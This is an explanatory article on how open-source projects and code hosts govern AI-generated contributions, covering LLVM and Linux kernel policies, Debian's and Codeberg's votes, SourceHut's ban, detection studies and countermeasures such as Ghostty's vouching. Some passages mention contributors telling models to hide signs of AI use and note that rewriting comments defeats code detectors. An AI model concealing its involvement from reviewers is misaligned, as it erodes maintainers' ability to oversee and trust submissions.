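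The condition doesn't directly exclude vibe coding, because someone who has never opened a file can still describe in plain words what she wanted and tried. It does make vibe coding harder to hide. Its main drawback is that people who don't write English well find it harder to meet. Directus, a tool for managing databases, avoids this by letting contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate their messages, but this makes it harder for maintainers to tell whether AI translated a contributor's thoughts or generated them.

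### Keeping changes small and agreeing on them first

Hugging Face's transformers had more flagged slop than any other project in the study by Raskin and colleagues, but it still welcomes AI-assisted contributions if they are "coordinated, scoped, and verified to keep review load manageable". "Scoped" means that each contribution should do a limited job. Large generated changes cause trouble even when an expert sends them. After a member of the committee that runs Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code, more than 80 developers signed a petition asking the project to ban AI-assisted contributions.

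Small changes are quicker to review, and a maintainer can take them over if the contributor disappears. But a size limit does little against slop, because the typical pull request that maintainers flagged as slop changed only 37 lines.

Some projects also ask contributors to agree on a change beforehand, which helps avoid competent changes that nobody wanted. Docusaurus had received unsolicited, obviously generated features of a thousand lines, and it now says that "significant changes require prior communication and approval from the team". PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants every pull request to have an issue that somebody can act on. If the app's maintainers had said in an issue that they were already rewriting the date screen, nobody would have spent an evening on the filter or half an hour reviewing it.

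Requiring approval before a contribution doesn't exclude vibe coding either, because someone can get a feature approved and then vibe-code it. It also moves part of the work to the issue tracker, where text is as easy to generate as code. The requirement also discourages people who fix something in their spare time and would gladly have contributed the fix.

The 13 projects that rely on their ordinary rules ask much the same of every contributor, whether or not they use AI. curl's licensing and quality requirements, for example, apply "independent if AI is used or not". Maintainers therefore don't have to work out who used which tools. The drawback is that a newcomer with an agent may not realise that "understand your change", which contributors used to do almost automatically, is now a real condition.

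### Extractive contributions at LLVM

LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* combines nearly all of these conditions. Contributors may use any tool, but there must be a "human in the loop" who reads and reviews all generated code and text before asking anyone else to look at it. Contributors are always the authors of their work and fully accountable for it, and they should be able to answer questions during review. The policy also covers design proposals, bug reports and review comments. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write pull request descriptions themselves, using tools for translation or copy-editing if needed.

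LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they fully understand, and says that passing a maintainer's feedback to an LLM "doesn't help anyone grow". This warning closely fits the case of the newcomer who received more than 100 review comments on code they themselves called terrible.

The rule also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval, such as the @claude agent on GitHub. Review tools may not post their own comments, but contributors can choose to use them if a person checks the output.

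LLVM takes its reasoning from *Working in Public*, a book about open source by Nadia Eghbal. A contribution is "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more from the people who run the project than it gives them. LLVM's golden rule is that the project should gain more from a change than maintainers put into reviewing it. This is close to the break-even calculation for maintainers, but it counts the benefit to the whole project, not only the hours one maintainer saves. According to LLVM, maintainers would often review anything before LLMs, because sending a change was a sign that the person might stay.

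Many extractive contributions have nothing to do with AI, such as an enormous patch that someone spent a month writing by hand and no one asked for. The golden rule and the human-in-the-loop rule can also give different answers. Suppose a person who can't program has an agent write a one-line fix, with a test that fails without it. The patch passes the golden rule because a maintainer could check it in two minutes, but LLVM would reject it under the human-in-the-loop rule because its sender hasn't reviewed it in any useful sense. LLVM probably loses little by refusing such patches, since a maintainer would have to open each one to find out whether it was good.

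LLVM forbids AI altogether for issues labelled "good first issue", even when the contributor understands every line of the code. These issues are rarely urgent, and maintainers keep them so that newcomers can learn, as Shambaugh did with his exercise at matplotlib. Hora and colleagues found two policy changes elsewhere that add a similar rule for easy issues.

When an LLVM maintainer thinks a contribution breaks the project's policy, she pastes in a standard reply asking the sender to justify it. The sender can make the change smaller, simpler or more useful. If that fails, the maintainer can label it "extractive" and ask moderators to lock the conversation. LLVM admits that nobody can weigh size, complexity and usefulness objectively, and it leaves the decision to its maintainers.

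LLVM also requires contributors to label changes that contain a lot of generated content, for example with an "Assisted-by" trailer. It wants the labels to help reviewers and isn't trying to record which parts of the compiler a model wrote.

### The Linux kernel's signature and trailer

Kernel developers discussed AI at their 2025 Maintainers Summit, where Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus, and two documents followed. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools.

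The broader one, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, dates from January 2026 and also covers older tools that rewrite code automatically. It exempts spelling corrections, autocomplete and mechanical renaming, but not a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up. Contributors should name their tools, describe how they tested the change and, if a few prompts produced most of the code, include those prompts. They must "understand and … be able to defend everything" they submit, which excludes vibe coding.

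The guidelines let individual maintainers decide how to handle a generated patch. They may treat it like any other, reject it outright or review it after everything else. They may also suggest a better prompt instead of specific corrections, though Lamb, who complained that he could talk to the model himself, might not think that worth his time.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* includes the rule that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". Only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who signs must also review all the generated code and check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's. The certificate itself covers only the right to submit the code, so the duty to review it is additional.

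The document also sets out steps for using AI to find bugs. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant must try to write a small program that triggers it, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write and test a fix, and state plainly anything it couldn't check. It must never send the report itself. These steps move work from the maintainers to the reporter. The kernel's developers assume that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it, but a person usually had to write the fix for the bugs that Anthropic's scanner found in curl.

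The kernel has had the most trouble with its disclosure trailer. The trailer originally named the agent and the model, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, wrote a patch that shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and was of little use to reviewers. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated the patch three weeks later but hesitated to apply it without a clear consensus, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers before accepting patches. The shorter form went into the documentation.

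Jeff Layton had meanwhile proposed dropping the trailer, arguing that many people ignored it and nobody could say what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied that he wanted a signal that someone had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly. If people lied about it, he wrote, "that's on them" (quoted in Koolstra, 2026).

But the trailer gives little detail about how a contributor used AI. In the same discussion, another developer asked how much help should require the trailer, listing cases from a patch vibe-coded in one go to one the contributor had carefully reviewed. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that without the trailer he couldn't tell whether or how somebody had used an LLM, and with it he still couldn't tell how. Konstantin Ryabitsev had agents add a few words, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which is more informative but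 still doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

By October Levin himself was proposing to remove the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the coming version of Linux carried the trailer, and that developers believed actual AI use was much higher. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule and others left the trailer out on purpose, so maintainers couldn't conclude anything from its absence. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations are worth having even if some people ignore them. Torvalds replied that the kernel wouldn't make rules against using particular tools, and that what counts is whether developers understand what they are doing. As of 16 October, several prominent maintainers supported the proposal, but it had not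 been merged.

Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. According to a report quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), they would like this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the permanent history. That serves a reviewer about as well as the trailer did. LPAR objects that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will be able to tell whether generated code is to blame. That is a loss, but a smaller one than it sounds, because a record covering perhaps a fraction of the generated patches couldn't have settled the question. Either way, the guidelines still require contributors to understand and defend their patches.

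### Projects that welcome vibe-coded changes

Only nine of the 281 policies call for less than a high level of human involvement, and three of those call for a low level. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, announces "AI/Vibe-Coded PRs Welcome!" and would like contributors to include their prompts or a log of the session. It also tells agents to answer its review bots' comments. Gemini Voyager, an add-on for Google's chatbot, tells contributors that they "do not need to fully understand every line of code" that an agent generates.

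It makes sense to ask for prompts. If the sender can't explain the code, her prompts at least show what she wanted, which the diff doesn't. A maintainer who dislikes the result can adjust the prompt and run it again with a better model. Plate's approach works only if the maintainers are willing to understand the code themselves or let tools do much of that work. That is easier to justify in a chatbot add-on than in a compiler, where a subtle mistake can end up in every program it compiles.

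Hora and colleagues didn't examine how such pull requests turn out, so their study doesn't show whether welcoming them benefits a project. Several of the most welcoming projects make AI tools themselves. The developers of goose, a coding agent, don't ask contributors to disclose AI use, because it would be odd to contribute to an agent without having used one.

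## What happened when Debian and Codeberg put it to a vote?

Most of the rules described so far came from a few maintainers, a council or a steering committee, but in the summer of 2026 two much larger groups voted on theirs. In July the members of Codeberg, a non-profit code-hosting platform, voted to stop hosting projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. In August the developers of Debian, a Linux distribution that volunteers have run since 1993, rejected a ban on AI contributions and chose a text that neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. SourceHut, a smaller host, adopted the strictest rule of the three that month, but its staff made the decision.

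### Debian's eight proposals

In May 2024, soon after Gentoo's decision, a Debian developer suggested that the project consider its own policy. *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that few people in the discussion liked the tools, but few wanted to ban them. In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum, a former project leader, posted a draft called *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), which drew on policies from the Linux Foundation, Fedora and Matplotlib. He said he had used AI to improve the draft and that an AI tool had suggested one of its clauses.

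By the time Debian voted, a revised version of Nussbaum's text was competing with seven other proposals. The vote was a general resolution, which is open to all of Debian's developers, who numbered 1,045 at the time. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the text of every proposal.

Matthias Geiger proposed the outright ban, a clause forbidding contributions made with any help from LLMs. He wanted to add it to the Social Contract, the short document that sets out Debian's promises to its users and to free software. The clause covered packaging (the files that turn a program into something Debian can install), Debian's own tools, its websites, and its documentation and translations. Like Gentoo's ban, it didn't cover the outside programs that Debian packages. Debian could still have shipped the expenses app if an agent had written all of it, but a developer couldn't have used an LLM to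 help package it.

One of Geiger's four reasons was copyright. He pointed out that Debian already refuses human-written software with an unclear licence, and saw no reason to make an exception for LLM output, whose legal status is unsettled.

On quality, he argued that models are especially unsuited to packaging because every package is different and the conventions have changed over the years, so a model mixes old practices with new ones. He expected broken "watch files", which help Debian notice new releases of a program, and invented copyright information. An experienced packager might find the result useful, but a newcomer wouldn't know how to fix it. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because a good agent can build the package, run Debian's checks and test the watch file. Invented copyright information is harder to catch, since somebody has to compare it with the program's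 actual licences.

On community, he argued, much as Zig does, that newcomers who depend on a model don't learn enough to replace a developer who burns out. On ethics, he wrote that AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages for training, had made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable and forced its administrators to make ordinary visitors pass checks. He also objected to the resources that training consumes.

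Gard Spreemann's proposal, "Debian is created by humans", was narrower. It barred the output of generative AI from direct contributions but let developers use the tools to explore, research, analyse and criticise. Spreemann worried that people who generate material leave the extra checking to others, which erodes trust within the project. He took the idea from the GCC and Rust policies.

The other proposals either accepted AI output or discouraged it without a general ban. The table orders all eight by their margin of votes over "none of the above."

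| Proposal | AI output in Debian's own work | For and against, compared with "none of the above" | For and against, compared with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban LLM contributions via Social Contract | Forbidden, as is any AI assistance | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical | Discouraged; generated messages forbidden; disclosure compulsory | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| Debian is created by humans | Forbidden, but AI tools allowed | 213–192 | 139–251 |
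| Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker | Discouraged; disclosure appreciated | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work | Allowed; contributors should mark it | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions | Allowed; contributors should disclose significant use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| A cautious approach to generative AI | Discouraged; disclosure voluntary | 276–133 | 130–210 |
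| Responsible Use of Generative AI | Allowed; disclosure encouraged | 281–126 | – |

### Counting the ballots

Debian's developers rank the proposals, and the count compares the options two at a time.

Raphaël Hertzog, a Debian developer since 1998, published his ranking in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (Hertzog, 2026). He put first the two proposals that accept AI contributions while acknowledging concerns about the technology, then the two that discourage AI without forbidding it, then "Responsible Use", then "none of the above", and last the three he read as forbidding LLM use in various ways. In the contest between "Responsible Use" and "Debian is created by humans", his ballot counted for "Responsible Use", although he preferred four other proposals. A ballot that ranks two options equally counts for neither, so the totals in the table differ from one contest to another.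 Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) records 425 ballots, a turnout of about 41%.

In Debian's vote, a proposal first had to beat "none of the above". Most proposals needed only more votes for than against, but the ban would have changed the Social Contract, so it needed three votes for every one against. Of the 401 developers who preferred either the ban or "none of the above", about 301 would have had to prefer the ban. Only 144 did, with 257 against, so it would have failed under the ordinary rule too.

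That result alone could mean that some developers wanted a ban but didn't want to amend the Social Contract. "Debian is created by humans" is a better test, because it barred AI output without amending anything. A small majority preferred it to no resolution at all, by 213 to 192, but it lost to "Responsible Use" by 251 to 139. Even this milder ban was the choice of only about 36% of the developers who preferred one of the two.

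"Responsible Use" beat every other option in this way, so Debian didn't need its tie-breaking procedure. The closest rival was Nussbaum's proposal, which lost to "Responsible Use" by 203 to 148. It beat all the other options, though it beat "A cautious approach" by only 178 to 173.

The figures also show that developers could oppose a ban without having confidence in AI. Holger Levsen's climate proposal would have had Debian declare that LLM use speeds up the destruction of the planet, and developers preferred it to making no statement by 225 votes to 176. The proposal forbade nothing, and Levsen presented it as a position statement because LLM use is hard or impossible to detect. Many developers seem to have been willing to criticise the AI industry as long as they didn't have to tell one another how to work.

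### What the winning text requires

Marc Haber's winning proposal changes little. Contributors must meet the same standards of quality, correctness and licensing whatever tools they use, which is much like curl's position. Haber expects them to understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and says uploading it blindly is inconsistent with how Debian works. Debian's standards therefore rule out vibe coding in the strict sense, but not AI-assisted work. Debian takes no position on copyright and relies on contributors to submit only work whose legal status they can reasonably justify.

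According to the text, contributors should keep confidential material, such as security bugs that Debian hasn't yet made public, out of outside AI services unless they have explicit authorisation. Anyone who wants to file bugs in bulk or change many packages automatically should discuss it first, and a human has to oversee the process.

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that because disclosure is voluntary, reviewers have only the diff to go on, as they did a year ago. It also cites an analysis of more than 300 repositories by OX Security, a security company. The AI-written code was no worse than human code line for line, but there was so much of it that careful review was among the first things dropped. This is a fair worry about a policy that relies on review. Nussbaum's runner-up proposal would have asked for disclosure,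 but contributors could have ignored that as easily as many kernel developers ignored their trailer.

It is hard to tell whether disclosure decided the vote. "A cautious approach" also made disclosure voluntary, and it lost narrowly to Nussbaum's text. Nussbaum wrote his own proposal and also seconded the winning one, but eremophila, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, quotes him regretting that the winner didn't acknowledge concerns about the environment, licensing, free-software communities and the scraping of websites. He is slightly unfair on licensing, since Haber's text mentions the legal uncertainty but leaves it unresolved.

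### Codeberg's vote

Codeberg belongs to a German association whose active members vote on how to run it. In July 2026 they passed two motions. One committed Codeberg to never using the data of projects and users to train generative AI. The other, more controversial, changed the terms of use to exclude "vibe-coded" projects. It passed by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions. Voting closed on 22 July, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Turnout was around 50%, which implies roughly a thousand active members, about the number eligible to vote in Debian.

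One reason Codeberg gave is the expense of running its service. Its announcement reported that a type of storage drive it used to buy for €700 now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. Codeberg blames AI companies for the higher price and for crawlers that slow the service for everyone by reading every version of every page. It also reported that some projects with one developer and almost no users take up at least as much storage and machine time as some of its largest communities.

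An agent can do this easily because a host usually rebuilds and tests a project whenever somebody uploads a change. In an invented example, a build takes ten minutes on each of three operating systems. A hobbyist who uploads five changes a week uses two and a half hours of machine time a week. An agent that uploads 40 changes a day uses 20 hours a day, perhaps for an app that nobody has installed. Codeberg pays for machine time with donations.

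The new terms address only some of these costs. Turning away generated projects won't stop crawlers from reading Codeberg's pages or make drives cheaper. Codeberg did not publish figures for how much of its storage or machine time such projects use. Limits on both would have dealt with the heaviest users directly, including people who waste machine time without using AI.

But storage limits can't make Codeberg what it wants to be, a place where people improve software together. It complains that visitors can't tell an experienced developer's project from one that a model generated without meaningful oversight, the same problem Willison had with strangers' repositories. Some people tell their models to hide signs of AI use, while others are accused of using AI when they did the work themselves. Codeberg fears that as collaboration becomes less rewarding, more people will generate single-use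 programs for themselves, leaving less to collaborate on.

### What "mostly" means

The new clause forbids projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. Borisov quotes it in full in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* and notes that it makes no exception for generated code that a person has reviewed. The clause gives unclear copyright and a lack of safeguards against harmful code as reasons for the ban, and does not mention storage or trust.

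Codeberg published informal guidelines with the announcement. Projects are unlikely to be affected if they have an active community maintaining the software or a significant history from before LLMs. Maintainers who accepted generated contributions, knowingly or not, are also unlikely to be affected if they don't otherwise rely heavily on LLMs. Codeberg discourages small experiments and personal scripts but will probably tolerate them. Projects that may have to find another host include those that agents created autonomously, those "written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs", those that use far more resources than the people involved could have needed working by hand, and tools closely tied to LLMs. The same applies to users who send generated contributions to projects that forbid them, which gives those projects' bans some backing. Codeberg promised not to delete projects en masse.

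The guidelines are more lenient than the clause, but they leave the status of some projects unclear. For example, a ten-year-old program might have an active community and maintainers who review all new code but now have agents write nearly all of it. The program's community and history put it on the safe list, but its heavy use of LLMs puts it on the unwelcome one. Once agents have written more than half of the code, the clause excludes it.

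Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, is in a similar position. In *Codeberg Divides* (Ronacher, 2026), he writes that he couldn't say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written. He finds the rule vague, expects it to be hard to enforce, and predicts that people in the middle will leave. He would have preferred a complete ban if Codeberg wants no LLM involvement, or rules against spam and excessive resource use if those are its concern. He accepts that Codeberg has the right to decide by vote, but he wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral about the open-source software it holds, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee.

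Ronacher is right that the rule is vague, and that matters more for a host than for a single project. A maintainer who misjudges a host's terms may have to move the code, the bug reports and years of discussion, whereas a contributor who misjudges a project's policy loses one patch. Codeberg's present moderators may well treat people better by considering each case than by applying a fixed percentage, but nobody choosing a host for the next ten years knows who will be moderating it.

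The form of the vote may also have affected the outcome. Codeberg's members voted for or against one motion, so those who mainly wanted to stop the waste of machine time could not vote for a resource limit alone. Debian's developers could choose among eight texts, and a moderate one won. A ranked ballot at Codeberg might still have produced the same result, since 71% of those who took a side supported the motion.

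The Helium web browser reacted by removing its copies from Codeberg in August, according to Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*. Its departure may not have been only about AI, because Codeberg restricted cryptocurrency projects at about the same time (Posch, 2026, *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*). Geiger listed Codeberg's policy among the sources for his Debian ban, and Librecast (2026), a networking project, linked to it as a precedent when it published its own refusal of AI in November.

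### SourceHut goes further

SourceHut had been considering restrictions for some time when Codeberg announced its own. SourceHut says the users it asked broadly supported restrictions, but its staff made the decision. Its founder, Drew DeVault, announced the decision on 27 August, and the terms took effect for new projects on 10 September.

They prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or other generative AI. Codeberg tolerates a little generated code, but SourceHut's ban covers any AI help with code, artwork, bug tickets or emails. Software with generative AI features is also unwelcome, even if people wrote all the code.

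The main exception comes from the word "original". People may keep copies of outside projects with looser rules, such as the Linux kernel, and prepare their own kernel patches on SourceHut, but the kernel project itself couldn't make SourceHut its main home. Private use is discouraged but allowed, so a developer may ask an LLM to review her code or look for security holes and then write the fix herself. Existing projects that used AI may stay if they stop using it, and SourceHut says it will act against anyone who harasses them. Those that want to continue have to move, but there is no fixed deadline and the staff offer to help.

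SourceHut makes the same practical complaints as Codeberg, including wasted builds, crawlers and hardware prices, but says its reasons are mostly political and ethical. Its biggest concern is the climate. Like other projects, it objects to how AI companies got their training data and whom they underpay, and it adds that governments use AI for surveillance and deportation. It accepts that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results with them, but doesn't think this outweighs the harm.

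In the announcement, SourceHut explains why a code host should take a position on AI but not on, for example, Palestine. It thinks its staff know too little about that conflict to make useful policy on it, whereas software development and open source are their own field. This principle is sensible but supports only part of the case, because a software host knows about copyleft, maintainers' workload and the cost of builds, but much less about electricity grids, labour markets or psychiatric harm from chatbots, which make up much of the argument. DeVault argues more convincingly that software engineers help to decide how widely people use AI, so their refusal may matter more than one person taking shorter showers.

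Some users are leaving. One of them, Hårek, writes in *Goodbye SourceHut* that he uses LLMs for proofreading and routine work on his projects and doesn't plan to stop. SourceHut hasn't softened the rule since. In mid-November it still displayed the announcement on its home page and advertised "No AI features whatsoever".

### A host and a distribution

Codeberg and SourceHut pay for storage and machine time for every project they accept, and they don't read the code. They don't have the staff to judge whether a project's author understands it, so a rule about where the code came from is a crude substitute. Debian is short of people to prepare and review packages. Its developers already read work before uploading it, at least in principle, and can reject a bad package without asking who wrote it. Banning AI would have saved them some time, but Debian would also have lost the developers who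 use AI and didn't want to stop.

The voters were also in different positions. Debian's ban would have restricted the voters' own work, so its result is better evidence of what people will accept for themselves. Codeberg's ban applies to anyone with an account, including the many users who don't belong to the association and had no vote, and SourceHut's users could only give an opinion. None of the three polled open-source developers in general, and people who care enough to join a non-profit alternative to GitHub are probably more sceptical of AI than most.

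A host's refusal interferes more with other people's projects, since it overrides whatever their maintainers decided about AI, but it is also easier to escape. SourceHut suggests that those who leave move to GitHub or Forgejo, or run SourceHut's free software on their own servers. A Debian developer who can't accept a project-wide rule has no equivalent option except leaving the project. Hertzog expected some developers to stop contributing if Debian forbade LLMs and others to quit if it accepted them. He would like Debian to add that each maintainer or team may refuse AI-assisted work in the packages they look after.

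## Can the rules be enforced, and who bears the cost?

Holger Levsen asked Debian for a statement of position because he thought LLM use was hard or impossible to detect. He was right about careful use. Suppose the developer who found the missing day in the date filter submits her corrected version. It is a few lines long and follows the app's style because the agent read the surrounding code, and there are few sensible ways to compare two dates. If she also writes the description herself, a reviewer has no evidence that an agent wrote the code.

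Maintainers do catch a lot of careless use, though mostly through what surrounds the code.

### What gives careless use away

Some tools identify themselves by adding a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to the commit message, crediting themselves as co-author, or opening pull requests from their own accounts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats such marks as a lower bound on AI use. A developer who accepts suggestions inside her editor, or commits an agent's changes under her own name, may leave none. A squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one, can erase the marks, and anyone who wants to hide the tool can delete the line from the commit message. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, a search for agents' own accounts undercounted the use of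 Claude Code by a factor of 30.

Maintainers seldom have a signature to point to. Raskin and colleagues found only seven flagged pull requests in which a maintainer cited one. The maintainers of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, look for long, unedited prose, tests that don't exercise the change, and padded commit messages. In 82 of the flagged requests, the maintainer cited the author's profile, for instance a new account that had opened several requests in a short time. A bot on Hugging Face's transformers project flags new accounts and accounts that have forked an unusual number of repositories within 24 hours.

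Overlong text and several pull requests in a short time are signs of haste, which is what most maintainers object to anyway. But a nervous beginner may also write too much and open three requests in their first week, while a patient person using an agent shows none of these signs. Asking contributors doesn't help much either. They disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the flagged requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

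### How often detectors are wrong

Software that detects AI use from the code itself would be fairer if it worked. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 existing detectors and one of their own on code from recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They counted a file as AI-involved if a model had written any part of it, and set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written files.

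Six of the detectors need no training and rely on the assumption that machine-written code is more predictable to a language model than human code. At that setting they caught less than 1% of the AI-involved files, which is no better than guessing. The researchers' own detector uses two variants of a small code model, one trained on AI-written files and one on human-written files, and compares how likely each code fragment is under each variant. Its best version caught 48.4%.

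Suppose a project receives 1,000 files, 300 of them with some AI code. At those rates, the detector flags about 145 of the 300. It also wrongly flags seven files that people wrote unaided, so roughly one flag in 22 is false.

A real project would probably do worse than the average, because the detector is much weaker on edits than on whole files, and most pull requests are edits. On a scale where calling every file human scores between 33 and 40, the detector scored 83 to 91 on files that a model had written in full, but 50 on files where a model had filled gaps in human code. On an outside benchmark of code that people and AI had written together, where the typical AI passage was two lines long, the best version caught only 19% of the files. If 300 of 1,000 files involved AI, it would correctly flag 57 and falsely flag seven, so about one accusation in nine would be false.

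The detector is also easy to weaken. When Xu and colleagues ignored the comments in the code, the share that a simpler version of it caught fell from 47% to 21%. A contributor who rewrites the comments in her own words may well escape detection, and contributors who tidy up generated text at a project's request also remove some of the evidence.

Xu and colleagues also ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, and its false-alarm rate stayed under 1%. But in some less common programming languages, the rate was about ten times the overall figure. A version that marks individual lines flagged about one in six human-written lines. Those highlights would be close to worthless as evidence, but a maintainer who saw them on a stranger's contribution would treat them as evidence.

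### Ten countermeasures

Projects therefore rely mostly on blunter methods. Hora and colleagues found 188 instances of countermeasures against slop in the 281 policies they studied and sorted them into ten kinds.

| Countermeasure | Instances | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% | rqlite, a database, may close without comment |
| Ban or block the sender | 39 | 20.8% | oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, bans repeat offenders |
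| Bar autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Zed, a code editor |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% | mypy, a Python checker, closes newcomers' mostly generated requests |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% | Docusaurus |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% | llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% | vitest, a testing tool |
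| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | Kilo Code, a coding agent, asks for no more than three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | PocketBase, a small backend for apps |
| Denounce the sender publicly | 3 | 1.6% | Ghostty |

The table counts what projects threaten in writing, so it doesn't show how often they follow through. It also undercounts the measures in the last few rows, because a project can cap or close pull requests in its settings without writing a policy.

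Maintainers still do most of the enforcement by hand. In the data from Raskin and colleagues, a maintainer closed 90% of the flagged requests and a bot closed 5.9%. Someone has to open each request, decide whether it looks suspicious and close it. Vitest's maintainers instead label a request "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. This leaves the next step to the sender, and a wrongly suspected sender can reply in a sentence if she sees the message in time.

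### Vouching at Ghostty

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, uses AI heavily in his own work. In August 2025, he began requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that within weeks about half of all Ghostty pull requests included a disclosure. That is far above the rates in the Linux kernel or among flagged requests, so contributors in some communities do answer honestly when asked. However, the rule didn't reduce the number of bad requests. *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports that when Hashimoto tightened the policy in January 2026, he estimated that bad requests had increased at least tenfold. The new policy required AI-assisted requests to relate to an issue that the project had accepted.

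In February he added a vouching system. First-time contributors now open a discussion and explain, in their own words, what they want to do. If a maintainer replies "vouch", a program adds the contributor's account name to a text file in the repository. When someone opens a pull request, another program checks that file and closes the request if the author isn't listed. Contributors need to be approved only once.

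A maintainer can also reply "denounce", which puts a minus sign before the name and blocks the account. Ghostty's list of denounced accounts is public. The tool's documentation, *Vouch*, by mitchellh (Hashimoto's account name), describes how one project can use another's lists to trust and block the same people. Hashimoto calls the system experimental and lets each project decide who qualifies.

People could escape curl's bans by opening a new account. Vouching avoids this problem because Ghostty accepts nothing from an account until someone vouches for it. The tool also has a milder mode that blocks only denounced accounts, but people could escape those blocks with a new account.

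Vouching appeals to maintainers mainly because a short request to be vouched for takes much less time to read than a diff. A model can write the request too, so the maintainer still has to judge whether a person wrote it. Sharing lists between projects is riskier. If one maintainer denounces someone by mistake, every project that reads the list repeats the mistake, and the documentation describes no appeal. Projects would have to create their own appeal process, since the system leaves the rules to them.

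Vouching isn't tied to GitHub, which is useful because Hashimoto announced in April that Ghostty would move elsewhere (*Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, 2026).

### Closing the door at tldraw

In January 2026 Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing software tldraw, announced a simpler policy. The project would automatically close pull requests from outsiders, though they could still report bugs and join discussions.

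Part of the trouble started with Ruiz's own tools. His Claude Code command turned his rough notes into issues on the public tracker, and some of those issues were poor. Outsiders fed them to their own agents and sent back plausible changes that solved the wrong problem. Ruiz asked why he should have somebody else write the code if that had become the easiest part. Lamb makes the same point about contributors who only relay messages, but Ruiz applied it to everybody.

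Ladybird, an independent web browser, also stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June, according to *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026). OpenAI's coding agent Codex accepts pull requests by invitation only. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes these as projects whose maintainers use agents heavily and no longer need outsiders to write code, but still want them to report problems and explain what the software should do.

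A rule that rejects contributions regardless of how the code was written is completely enforceable, because maintainers don't have to work out how anyone wrote it. It also excludes careful contributors who typed every line.

### GitHub's switches

For years GitHub gave projects no permanent way to block pull requests. A project could limit interactions temporarily or run a bot that closed requests after they arrived. In February 2026 GitHub added two settings, described in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). One turns pull requests off entirely and hides existing ones. The other leaves them visible but lets only collaborators, meaning people with permission to change the repository, open new ones.

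Under the second setting, a project can let a promising newcomer send changes only by giving her the power to alter its code directly, which few would do for a stranger. Jazzband, a group that maintained 84 Python projects by giving all its members that power, announced in March that it would shut down, and its founder blamed the flood of AI-generated submissions.

In June GitHub added a cap that works better for newcomers. A project chooses how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Anyone at the limit has to close one or get it merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, but requests that an agent opens count towards the limit of the person using it. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors without giving them any other permissions. Since August an organisation has been able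 to set the cap for all its repositories at once, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

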